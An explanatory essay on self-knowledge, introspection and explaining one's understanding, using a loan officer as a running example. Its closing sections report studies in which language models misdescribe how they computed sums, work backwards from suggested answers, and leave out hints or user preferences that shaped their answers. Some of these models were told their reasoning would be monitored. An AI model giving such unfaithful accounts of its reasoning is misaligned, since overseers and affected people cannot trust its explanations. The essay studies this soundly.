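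*Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) explains the method by separating two kinds of question people ask about themselves. "What is it that I feel about him?" is a theoretical question, which a person answers by discovering a feeling that is already there. "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?" is a deliberative question, which a person answers by making up their mind. When the officer considers the debts and concludes that the woman is a bad risk, he is settling what he believes, so he doesn't need evidence about himself. Moran calls this kind of answer an avowal. The officer is committed to it, and he can't dismiss a challenge by saying that he was only reporting something he had noticed in himself.

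Jane Heal objected that people often don't make up their own minds, because factors beyond their control do it for them. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran agreed that few beliefs come from explicit deliberation. He claimed only that people can sometimes reach a conclusion by weighing reasons, a capacity he called "partial, fragile, and imperfect". A person may answer a question about his belief by considering the world only to the extent that his reasons determine what he believes. Where they don't, he has to study himself as an outsider would. A loan officer might learn from the bank's statistics that he refuses applicants of one religion more often than others, and conclude that he distrusts them. Yet if someone asked him whether they were worse risks, he would look at the repayment figures and sincerely say no.

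Philosophers disagree about whether making up one's mind is a way of knowing it. Knowledge normally depends on the thing known, whereas Moran emphasises people's control over their own thoughts. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018) defends the rival view that self-knowledge rests on empirical justification, and denies that this makes people mere observers of their own minds. Boyle (2019, 2024) tries to avoid choosing between these views by arguing that consciously believing something already includes a tacit awareness of believing it, which reflection can make explicit.

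### Doubts about present experience

People may misjudge their current experience as well as their beliefs. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people are "broadly inept" at knowing what they are experiencing. One of his examples is that people misjudge how much of their visual field is clear, even while they are looking. A woman reading a page may think that she sees most of it sharply at once, but if she keeps her eyes fixed on one word, she will find that she can't read the words a few lines away.

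Schwitzgebel also draws on disagreements that introspection should be able to settle, such as whether thinking feels like anything beyond the images and emotions that come with it. In one study, he and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt closely questioned a woman about samples of her experience. At the end, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel still sceptical.

One reply, from *Cognitive Phenomenology* on The Brains Blog, is that introspection reveals the observable aspects of experience but not their underlying nature. If so, two people might describe their thoughts equally well and still disagree about whether thinking consists entirely of images and feelings. This doesn't explain the mistake about the printed page, because how clearly one sees is about as observable as anything could be. Maja Spener's 2024 proposal fits that case better. She distinguishes deliberate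 attention to an experience from passive awareness of it and from later recollection, and argues that the reliability of each depends on how people use it. The reader went wrong by relying on a general impression, and she corrected herself partly by paying closer attention.

Schwitzgebel's examples suggest that the officer's report "I had a bad feeling about her file" is less reliable than it sounds. They concern experience, so they don't show that he is wrong about his beliefs or his reasons. Schwitzgebel thinks people's judgments about the world are more secure than their judgments about their experience. The officer can be surer that the woman's payments take up 43 per cent of her income than of how he felt when he read the figure.

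### Reports as data

Researchers can use what people say about their own minds without first deciding whether introspection is reliable. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) recommends a method he calls heterophenomenology, the study of someone else's experience. The researcher interprets a person's words and catalogues what she believes about her own experience. He treats her as the authority on how things seem to her, but leaves open whether her beliefs are true. Dennett admits that this neutrality can be rather creepy. For example, if someone burst into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would record that as the subject's belief and ask her to say more.

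He illustrates the method with Roger Shepard's experiments on mental rotation. People saw two drawings and had to say whether they showed the same object from different angles. Most said that they turned one object in their imagination until it matched the other. Shepard tested this account by measuring how long they took. The time rose steadily with the angle, as though they were turning the image at about 60 degrees per second. This supported their account but didn't prove it, and other researchers soon proposed different explanations of the timing.

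David Chalmers thinks Dennett is too neutral about people's reports of their experience, and that researchers should accept these reports as a guide to experience unless they have a specific reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged his critics to name an experiment that their approach allows and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that both approaches allow the same experiments, but said they differ in how to interpret the results.

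Schwitzgebel's more basic complaint, in *Dennett on Fictions* (2006), is that Dennett sometimes says people get their experience wrong and sometimes seems to suggest that there are no facts about experience underlying their reports. Schwitzgebel can't reconcile these claims, because people can't be wrong about their experience if there are no such facts, just as a novelist can't make factual errors about a world she has invented.

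This complaint matters less for loans. Whether the woman would have got her loan at nine o'clock is a matter of fact, whatever the officer says. Following Dennett, the bank would record "the officer believes that he refused her because of her debts" and then look for evidence of whether this was true. If the evidence showed that he was wrong, the bank would still have to explain why he believed what he said.

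### What the officer can and can't vouch for

The theories differ most in how they explain mistakes. Carruthers predicts that people will misread themselves in the situations where an onlooker would misread them. This fits the split-brain patient and the shovel, and choice blindness, since anyone who saw a participant holding a photograph would assume she had chosen it. Inner-sense theorists usually say that people sometimes consult the monitor and sometimes interpret themselves, and that confabulation comes from interpretation. Carruthers replies that they can't predict which method a person will use, so their theory can explain each mistake only after the fact.

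The second method, self-interpretation, also makes the monitor, or inner sense, hard to test. Researchers might look for people whose monitor is damaged, but such people could presumably still interpret themselves and give plausible answers. In *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, Roche sees self-interpretation, which also produces confabulation, as the main obstacle.

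Fiala and Nichols (2009) tried to tell the two methods apart by how sure people are. They argued that people who confabulate typically have low confidence in what they say, unlike people who are supposedly introspecting. The choice-blindness experiments are some evidence against this claim, since raters judged that participants sounded just as confident when explaining a swapped photograph as when explaining one they had chosen. But those participants were explaining a choice, and people might be less sure when they misreport a belief.

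Moran's account may help explain why people offer a reason at all when they could say they don't know, though it doesn't predict when they will confabulate. Sophie Keeling argued in 2018 that people confabulate because they believe they are obliged to know the reasons for their attitudes. A shopper who thought her preference had merely happened to her, like a sneeze, would feel no such obligation.

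Moran also gives the best explanation of how "I judged her a bad risk" can carry authority without describing any mechanism. While the officer was weighing the debts, only he could decide what to conclude. His answer also binds him afterwards. If he approves the next applicant with the same debts and a similar history, the woman can fairly ask what the difference was. For Carruthers, by contrast, the officer is only an interpreter of himself with unusually good evidence, and the woman could in principle tell him that he had misread himself.

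But his authority doesn't cover the whole of "I refused her because I judged her a bad risk". When he looks at her debts again, he can tell whether they justify a refusal. Moran's condition, however, is that the officer's reasons determined what he concluded. Looking at the debts can't show him whether they did, because they would look just as high if his dislike of her religion, or the time of day, had really led him to refuse. The woman is also asking about a past decision, so he has to rely on memory or risk presenting a new judgment as the old one.

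Some philosophers now think that people have several ways of knowing their own minds. If so, each theory may be right about different mental states, but Carruthers's question about when people use which method still needs an answer. The experiments on choices give part of one. People were most accurate about features they had deliberately compared, where they were making up their minds in much the way Moran describes. The students who wrote essays don't fit this pattern as well. Their answers to a plain question about an issue they had earlier called important still depended on which question came first.

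## Why is it harder to explain what one understands than what one decided?

The officer refused the woman once, shortly after one in the afternoon, and everything that caused the refusal had happened by then. He understood credit risk before he opened her file, and he still understands it when he is asleep. That understanding covers thousands of possible applications, most of which nobody will ever submit. To explain the refusal, he has to be right about one file, though a causal explanation also implies something about variations on it, such as whether he would have approved her at 38 per cent. A full explanation of what he understands would have to fit borrowers he has never met.

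### What a person has when she understands something

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than a feeling or an event in the mind. The feeling of having understood can occur without understanding, and vice versa. Someone who understands a thing can correctly infer how it would behave if something about it were different. She might show this by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or explaining it.

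According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), many philosophers think that a person who understands something grasps how things depend on one another. Whether a family defaults, for instance, depends on its savings and on how steady its wages are, and its savings depend partly on its debts. Stephen Grimm compares this grasp to a map that can move. The person has to be able to change one value and work out what happens to the others, not just believe that the dependencies exist.

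Other philosophers emphasize what people can do with this grasp. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before. Alison Hills gives the example of someone who hears that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. He may believe this on another person's word and still have only a dim idea of how owing help supports the claim that giving is right. On Hills's account, he understands it when he can draw further conclusions from the connection.

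Some philosophers doubt that any of this is special to understanding. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities "especially unspecial", because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability, since a person who knows it would also have noticed if the light had been green. They may be right that the officer's ability is of the same kind, but there is far more of it to explain, because it covers every combination of income, debts, savings and bad luck, while a traffic light has only a few states.

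### Ryle's regress

A natural suggestion is that the officer's ability consists of rules he has learned, and that he could explain it by reciting them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked this picture in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he called it the intellectualist legend. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a person acts intelligently only if she first consults a rule for what she is doing.
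2. Consulting a rule is also something she can do intelligently or stupidly. She might pick a rule that has nothing to do with the case.
3. To consult the first rule intelligently, she must therefore first consult a second rule.
4. The same is true of the second rule and every later one, so she can never start.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't be defined as knowing that certain things are true.

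The bank's manual might tell officers to refuse anyone whose debts are too high for their circumstances. A foolish officer could follow this rule exactly and still consider the wrong circumstances. The bank could add a page explaining which circumstances matter, but he could misapply that page too.

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to a version of the argument that assumes a person must contemplate a fact in order to use her knowledge of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* calls this the contemplation argument. They argued that if contemplating is something she does on purpose, the assumption is false, because people use facts all the time without contemplating them. Someone leaving a room knows that turning the knob will open the door, and turns it without contemplating that fact. If contemplating isn't something she does on purpose, it needn't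 draw on any knowledge of how to do it, any more than digesting lunch does, and the regress stops at the first step. Stanley and Williamson held that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of knowing that something is the case. The rider knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she knows this in a practical manner.

This is a good reply to the contemplation argument, but Ryle's second step works even if the consulting isn't deliberate. If the wrong rule comes to the officer's mind automatically, he still judges the file badly. Stanley later proposed that automatic mechanisms bring the right knowledge to bear, which would end the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that this can't adequately explain skilled action. The objection seems fair for the officer at least, since much of what makes him better than a trainee would then lie in the mechanism and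 not in the facts it selects.

The two sides are closer than they sound when it comes to explaining oneself. A cyclist who knows in a practical manner that this is a way to ride may be able to tell a learner only "like this", and then demonstrate. Even if all her knowledge is knowledge of facts, she may not be able to put it into a sentence that would help anyone.

### Recognising a face

Michael Polanyi, who had told Turing in 1949 that a mind cannot be fully specified, later summed up his theory of tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is recognizing a face. A person can pick out a friend among a thousand strangers but usually can't say how. She must be relying on the friend's features, so she knows something about them that she can't tell. Polanyi thought she uses her awareness of the features to attend to the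 face. If she attends to the features one by one, she tends to stop seeing the face as a whole, much as a pianist may stumble when he starts thinking about his fingers.

Polanyi argued that a witness who puts together a likeness from a police stock of pictures of noses, mouths and hairlines still can't say how she matches the pictures to her memory. He was answering the objection that, with this help, she seems able to describe the face after all.

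His example shows that the witness can't say what she knows, but not that nobody else could, which is more or less what Turing had said to him. Software now recognises faces using numbers that an engineer can print out. But the witness couldn't recognise her friend by reading the printout, so a complete specification of an ability may be useless for teaching it. Some knowledge also stays unspoken only because nobody has asked the right questions. MYCIN's builders got a large set of rules from medical specialists, who had presumably never written most of them down. An officer who says "I just know" may be unable to explain, or may never have been asked the right questions, and a patient interviewer might need weeks to find out which.

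Strevens (2024) argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that a person understands why something happens only if she grasps the explanation, and that she grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. If he is right, understanding even the clearest explanation depends partly on this ability to recognise things without being able to say how. The officer can tell a trainee that families default when they have no slack, but she will understand this properly only when she can see from a file whether a family has any. He may be no better at explaining how he sees this than the witness is at describing a nose.

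### Going on in the same way

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a problem that is stranger because it arises even for a rule anyone can state. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and so on, and the pupil makes no mistakes in tests on numbers up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, but the pupil is baffled and says he went on in the same way.

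Everything the pupil wrote before 1,000 fits the rule "add 2". It also fits "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000", and endless other rules. The teacher can say that she meant "add 2", but the pupil thought he was adding 2. She can explain what "add 2" means, but he may take her explanation in an unexpected way as well. Supposing that a formula came into his mind doesn't help, since he would still have to apply it. So it is hard to say what his grasp of the rule consists in, if he has one.

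Saul Kripke made the problem sharper in 1982. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which matches addition on all the sums she has ever done:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have said 5. None of her earlier answers can prove him wrong. She might reply that she was always disposed to give the sum. Kripke thought this reply failed, partly because her dispositions don't cover numbers too long for her to take in, and partly because they include her mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, the answers she gets that way are still wrong.

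Philosophers disagree about whether Kripke read Wittgenstein correctly. Wittgenstein himself concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in how people follow or break the rule from case to case. People learn to apply a rule through training and a shared practice, which a further rule could not replace.

This argument shows that a teacher's explanation works only because the pupil is inclined to go on as she would, and that inclination isn't part of what she tells him. It doesn't show that people can't explain what they understand. If anybody can explain anything, a teacher can explain how to add 2, and nearly all pupils write 1,002 after 1,000 without further help.

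An explanation of a single decision depends on it much less. When the officer tells the woman that her debts were too high, he may mean "above 40 per cent of monthly income" or "above 40 per cent of monthly income, unless the income is seasonal". She earns a steady wage, so both rules give the same result for her. They give different results for a fisherman who earns everything between May and September. Like the pupil at 1,000, the trainee who learned the officer's rule from a hundred people on steady wages cannot work out from her examples what to do.

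### Must a person be able to say it?

Linda Zagzebski holds that people who understand something can articulate it. A chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex, may know that a chick is male without being able to say how she can tell. But it would be much odder to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't describe how anything in it depended on anything else. Grimm, by contrast, thinks that people can understand something without being able to articulate it.

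Their disagreement probably stems partly from their choice of examples. A person can do little except talk to show that she understands the Civil War. A mechanic who fixes every engine that comes into the garage, including unfamiliar ones, shows considerable understanding without saying a word. Ylikoski accepts this kind of tacit understanding, but says scientists must also be able to state the principles they rely on. Similarly, a bank has reason to demand more than good results from its officers, because it owes its applicants an answer in words.

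Even an articulate person may fail to pass on her understanding. The classicist Myles Burnyeat observed that telling someone a fact can give him knowledge of it, whereas expressing one's understanding doesn't give the listener that understanding in the same way. Grimm offers a counterexample in which a friend arrives late, says "traffic", and the person waiting understands at once. But this works because the listener already knows about roads and rush hours. The officer could likewise say "seasonal" to a colleague and be understood, but the word would explain little to someone in her first week on the job.

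### Zippers and helicopters

People also misjudge how much they can explain. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using explanations of a crossbow to show what low, medium and high ratings meant. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them and rated themselves again. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation to compare with their own.

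Their ratings fell, and Ylikoski reports that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an effect size of 0.49 for two of the original studies, meaning the ratings dropped by about half a standard deviation. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion doesn't extend to everything people know. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, summarise the original results, in which it was absent for procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and much smaller for facts (such as national capitals) and narratives (such as film plots). Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, suggest some reasons. People follow procedures far more often than they explain mechanisms, and they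 know when a recipe is finished. An explanation of a zipper has no obvious end, since one can always ask why the teeth hold. Explaining a decision is more like following a recipe, because the person at least knows which event the explanation has to lead to.

The basic effect has held up. Körner and colleagues found it for devices in three studies with 607 participants in all. It is less clear that the drop comes from discovering gaps in one's knowledge of the thing explained. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people rate six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. A comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. In the experiment that used only devices, the average ratings changed as follows:

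| What people did between ratings | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explained this device | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| Explained a different device | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| Copied a description of a bedroom | 3.56 | 3.37 |

Trying to explain a helicopter made people less sure they understood zippers, and about half the drop occurred in people who had explained nothing. In another experiment, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their understanding across different subjects, including snow, earthquakes and trade with China. Julianne Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, also found that the drop spread to devices people hadn't explained, and that some of it lasted a week. Participants seem to learn something general about themselves, perhaps that they are worse at explaining machines than they had assumed. The fall in the average is hard to explain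 by regression to the mean, a rival account Wilson mentions, because the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones.

The ambiguity of the question probably accounts for part of the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people who ask how a wireless speaker works usually want to know how to connect their phone. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told students from the start to rate their grasp of the physical workings, the drop in ratings disappeared for a hand-operated air pump and shrank for a zipper. But Meyers and colleagues specified in the device experiment that the ratings were about giving a complete causal chain, and they still found a drop.

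People who can't explain how a zipper works can still do up a coat, and many could free a zipper that had caught on the lining, so failing to explain it doesn't mean they understood nothing. The experiments show that people who can use a thing easily tend to assume they could also explain it. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes most people's explanatory understanding as coarse and full of gaps, and adds that professional scientists may not be so different. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues have since found a related illusion about how other people make decisions.

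### Explaining as a way of learning

Explaining yesterday's refusal doesn't change the refusal, but if the officer explains credit risk, he may come to understand it better. The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues noticed something similar in 1989, when they asked eight college students to talk through worked examples from a physics textbook. The four who later did best on the problems, averaging 82 per cent, had produced about 15 explanations per example, while the other four, who averaged 46 per cent, had produced about three. Because there were so few students and the study didn't control who explained, this might only have meant that stronger students explain more.

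In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked fourteen eighth-graders to read 101 sentences about blood circulation and say after each one what it meant to them. Ten others read the same text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points for the students who explained and by 22 for the others. On the hardest questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. One of these questions was why the vein from the lungs to the heart has no valve. The text never says why, so a student has to work out that blood making such a short trip from the heart is still under enough pressure not to flow backwards.

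The students' remarks show how explaining might help. The students had read that a wall called the septum divides the heart, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. One student added that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which wasn't in the sentences the student had just read. The student was putting an understanding together out loud, rather than reporting one that already existed.

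Some of the gain may have come from extra time or pointed questions. The students who explained spent about two hours on the text, while the others spent just over one, and the experimenters also asked the explainers directly about the function of various parts. Later research is mixed but favourable on the whole. *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, by VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992), reports that students who explain examples to themselves also judge their own understanding more accurately, as one would hope after the zipper example. But according to *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a growing number of studies have found that asking for explanations improves some parts of learning and makes others worse.

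This makes it harder to find out what someone understands by asking. If the officer gives a fluent account of credit risk, it may accurately describe what he understands by the end of the conversation, but he may not have understood half of it when he judged the woman's file.

### What the loan officer could say about risk

Suppose the officer is about to retire, and the bank asks him to teach the trainee what he knows. He can tell her the 40 per cent limit and explain why debts matter and how savings or a second earner in the household affect his assessment. He understands these things rather than just knowing a list of rules, because he can say what would happen if one of them were different. But his understanding may be less complete than it feels. Gaviria and Corredor describe a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday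 ones.

He will find it harder to say what counts as enough savings, or a steady enough job. He could truthfully say that it depends, and name some of the things it depends on. To name them all, he would have to imagine every kind of borrower in advance, including some, like the fisherman, who might never have occurred to him.

The trainee would do better to ask about cases, as the examiner in Turing's imagined viva asked about particular words in a sonnet. She could describe a fisherman with six months' savings, then the same fisherman without them, and see whether the officer changes his decision. Each answer is a decision about one file, so he can explain it as he explained the refusal. After 200 such files, she might predict his decisions very well. She still wouldn't have a rule that settles the next file, but she may not need one if she has learned to judge new files as he does.

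Some of what the officer can't put into words may not be skill. His sense that something is off about an application might come from 20 years of watching people default, or from a dislike of the applicant's religion, and he may not be able to tell which. The chicken-sexer doesn't need to explain her methods, because the chicks grow up and everyone can see whether she was right. The bank can check some of the officer's judgments in a similar way, since it eventually learns which of his borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the people he refused would have.

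## Can a language model report how it reached an answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small Anthropic model that completed the sentence about Dallas, can also add 36 and 59. The researchers who traced how it produced "Austin" also traced this sum and found two parallel routes. On one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the two routes produced 95.

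The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But their graph for this version of the question showed the same two routes as before.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contained no obvious sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model had to supply the year. The volume number ends in 6, the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, which shows that the feature affects its answers.

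Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but it had to learn to do sums without such a guide. Anyone who learned addition at school could have given the same explanation, that the model carried the 1, so the model's account doesn't meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard of being more accurate than an outsider's guess.

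In 1949 Turing drew a similar contrast for people, between the method he followed at the blackboard and the neural mechanism underneath. But a person at a blackboard actually carries the 1. The model wrote down no steps, and its account doesn't match the only process the researchers found. The account is still a good justification, since carrying the 1 does show that the answer is 95.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

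The model explained its sum only after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, because the model processes that text as it continues. But a model can also write a chain of thought to fit an answer it already has. The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer as 4. The model cannot compute that cosine directly. Its chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead.

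Most tests of the chain of thought plant something in the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it, without looking inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early test from 2023. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their chains of thought defended the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

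In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that someone had taken it from the answer key without permission. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it:

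faithfulness rate = (switched answers with an acknowledgement) / (all switched answers)

Young measured this in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other language models. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Rate according to phrase search and panel (%) | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
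|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Most of these rates are far higher than Chen and colleagues', but they don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1's own rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent between the two studies. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and perhaps to updates to the model. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models according to Claude Sonnet 4 and first according to the other method. Some answers may also have changed for reasons other than the hint, which would make a model look less faithful than it is.

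The models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. According to Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases and the professor in 54 per cent. When the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it in only 36 per cent.

Young also counted hint-related keywords in the chain of thought and in the final answer shown to the user. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A bank that showed applicants only the final answer would therefore often leave out an influence that was recorded in the chain of thought.

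Exam hints are rather artificial. In Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, the question is whether a model admits to tailoring an answer to its user's preferences. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The model learned the user's political views either from the user's message or from a tool, a program that fetches material such as emails or notes. Some versions stated the preference outright, while in others the model had to infer it. The researchers calculated how often a model followed the preference without saying that it had decided to:

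unacknowledged rate = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers followed the preference and 60 per cent of those came without an acknowledgement, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

All 15 models that Gema and colleagues tested acknowledged the decision less often when the same words came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They also acknowledged it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them acknowledge it more. Only about half the answers followed the preference, and some of those might have taken the same side anyway, so a model that matched the preference without acknowledging it was not necessarily influenced by it. But the lower rate of acknowledgment is relevant to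 a bank whose model uses a tool to fetch an applicant's file, because a sentence about her religion would reach the model through that tool.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can't count as an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four requirements:

- Each step must matter, so that changing it would affect the conclusion.
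- The conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on some ulterior factor.
- The reasoning must disclose every critical cause.
- The reasoning must be sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law.

A chain of thought that rationalises a hinted answer fails the first three requirements. Other failures are easier to spot. For example, a model may wrongly calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without comment. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so something else must have produced the 13.

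Soundness seems out of place as a requirement, because a faithful account of a model's mistaken reasoning has to include the mistake. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still list soundness among the jointly necessary conditions. They could make their case without it, since the hint experiments already show failures of the other three.

To see whether researchers take the problem seriously, they also had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the method or safety argument relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model made the classifications.

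In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of activations, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. When they tested three small models, the usual hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced some of those chains with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than a fifth of the time, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. Further tests showed that a hint can affect an answer partly by changing the chain of thought, even when the chain never mentions the hint.

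They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They had each model write 128 chains of thought per question, kept the n that ended in the hinted answer, and counted the c that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 chains out of 10 mention the hint, the chance that a single chain mentions it is 0.20, but the chance that at least one in a set of four does is 1 − C(8, 4)/C(10, 4) = 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. For one of the models, this chance approached 0.9 with 16 chains when the hint was a professor's opinion. Extra chains hardly raised it for hints hidden in formatting or in computer-readable tags.

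This shows that the models could mention the professor, but it doesn't show that the chains that left the professor out were shortened versions of the same reasoning. Each chain is a separate run, and the hint may have affected each one differently. A person who has to rely on an explanation also usually sees only one. If the bank's model mentions the applicant's religion in one chain out of 16 and she receives one of the others, she won't learn that the model may have used her religion, whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful.

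An imperfect chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring a model for signs of trouble. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning need not exactly mirror the computation as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters. Gema and colleagues tested this by having two other language models look for answers that followed the user's preference. GPT-4o-mini, the older of the two, did better when it could read the chain of thought. GPT-5.6-Luna, the newer and better monitor, benefited only when the preference had come in the user's message. It did not benefit in the cases where the models being monitored disclosed least.

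Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring, so the two sides disagree less than a reader would expect from their titles. A bank has good reason to investigate if it reads in a chain of thought that the model is marking an applicant down for her religion, but it learns much less if it reads only about her debts.

### Inserting a concept into the activations

A chain of thought is about the question, so a model might write a poor one and still have some knowledge of its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such knowledge by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model what it noticed.

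To get a list of numbers representing the concept of capital letters, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert "thoughts" into it, added the list to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. The model answered that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting. In the control trial, with nothing inserted, it answered that it detected none.

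When Lindsey inserted a concept at a suitable layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and correctly named it about 20 per cent of the time. Other Claude models did so less often. The control trials matter because this rate is impressive only if a model rarely reports an insertion when none was made.

Lindsey sets four conditions for "introspective awareness" in a language model. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate. The report must also depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must register the state as a state before or while describing it.

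The last condition is the hardest to test. If researchers insert the concept of love and ask the model what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then produce "love" only because the insertion makes that word more likely. Lindsey asked instead whether the model detected an injected thought at all, because a bias towards the word "love" doesn't lead directly to the answer "yes". Opus 4.1 also reported the insertion before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence for the last condition and doesn't claim to have demonstrated it.

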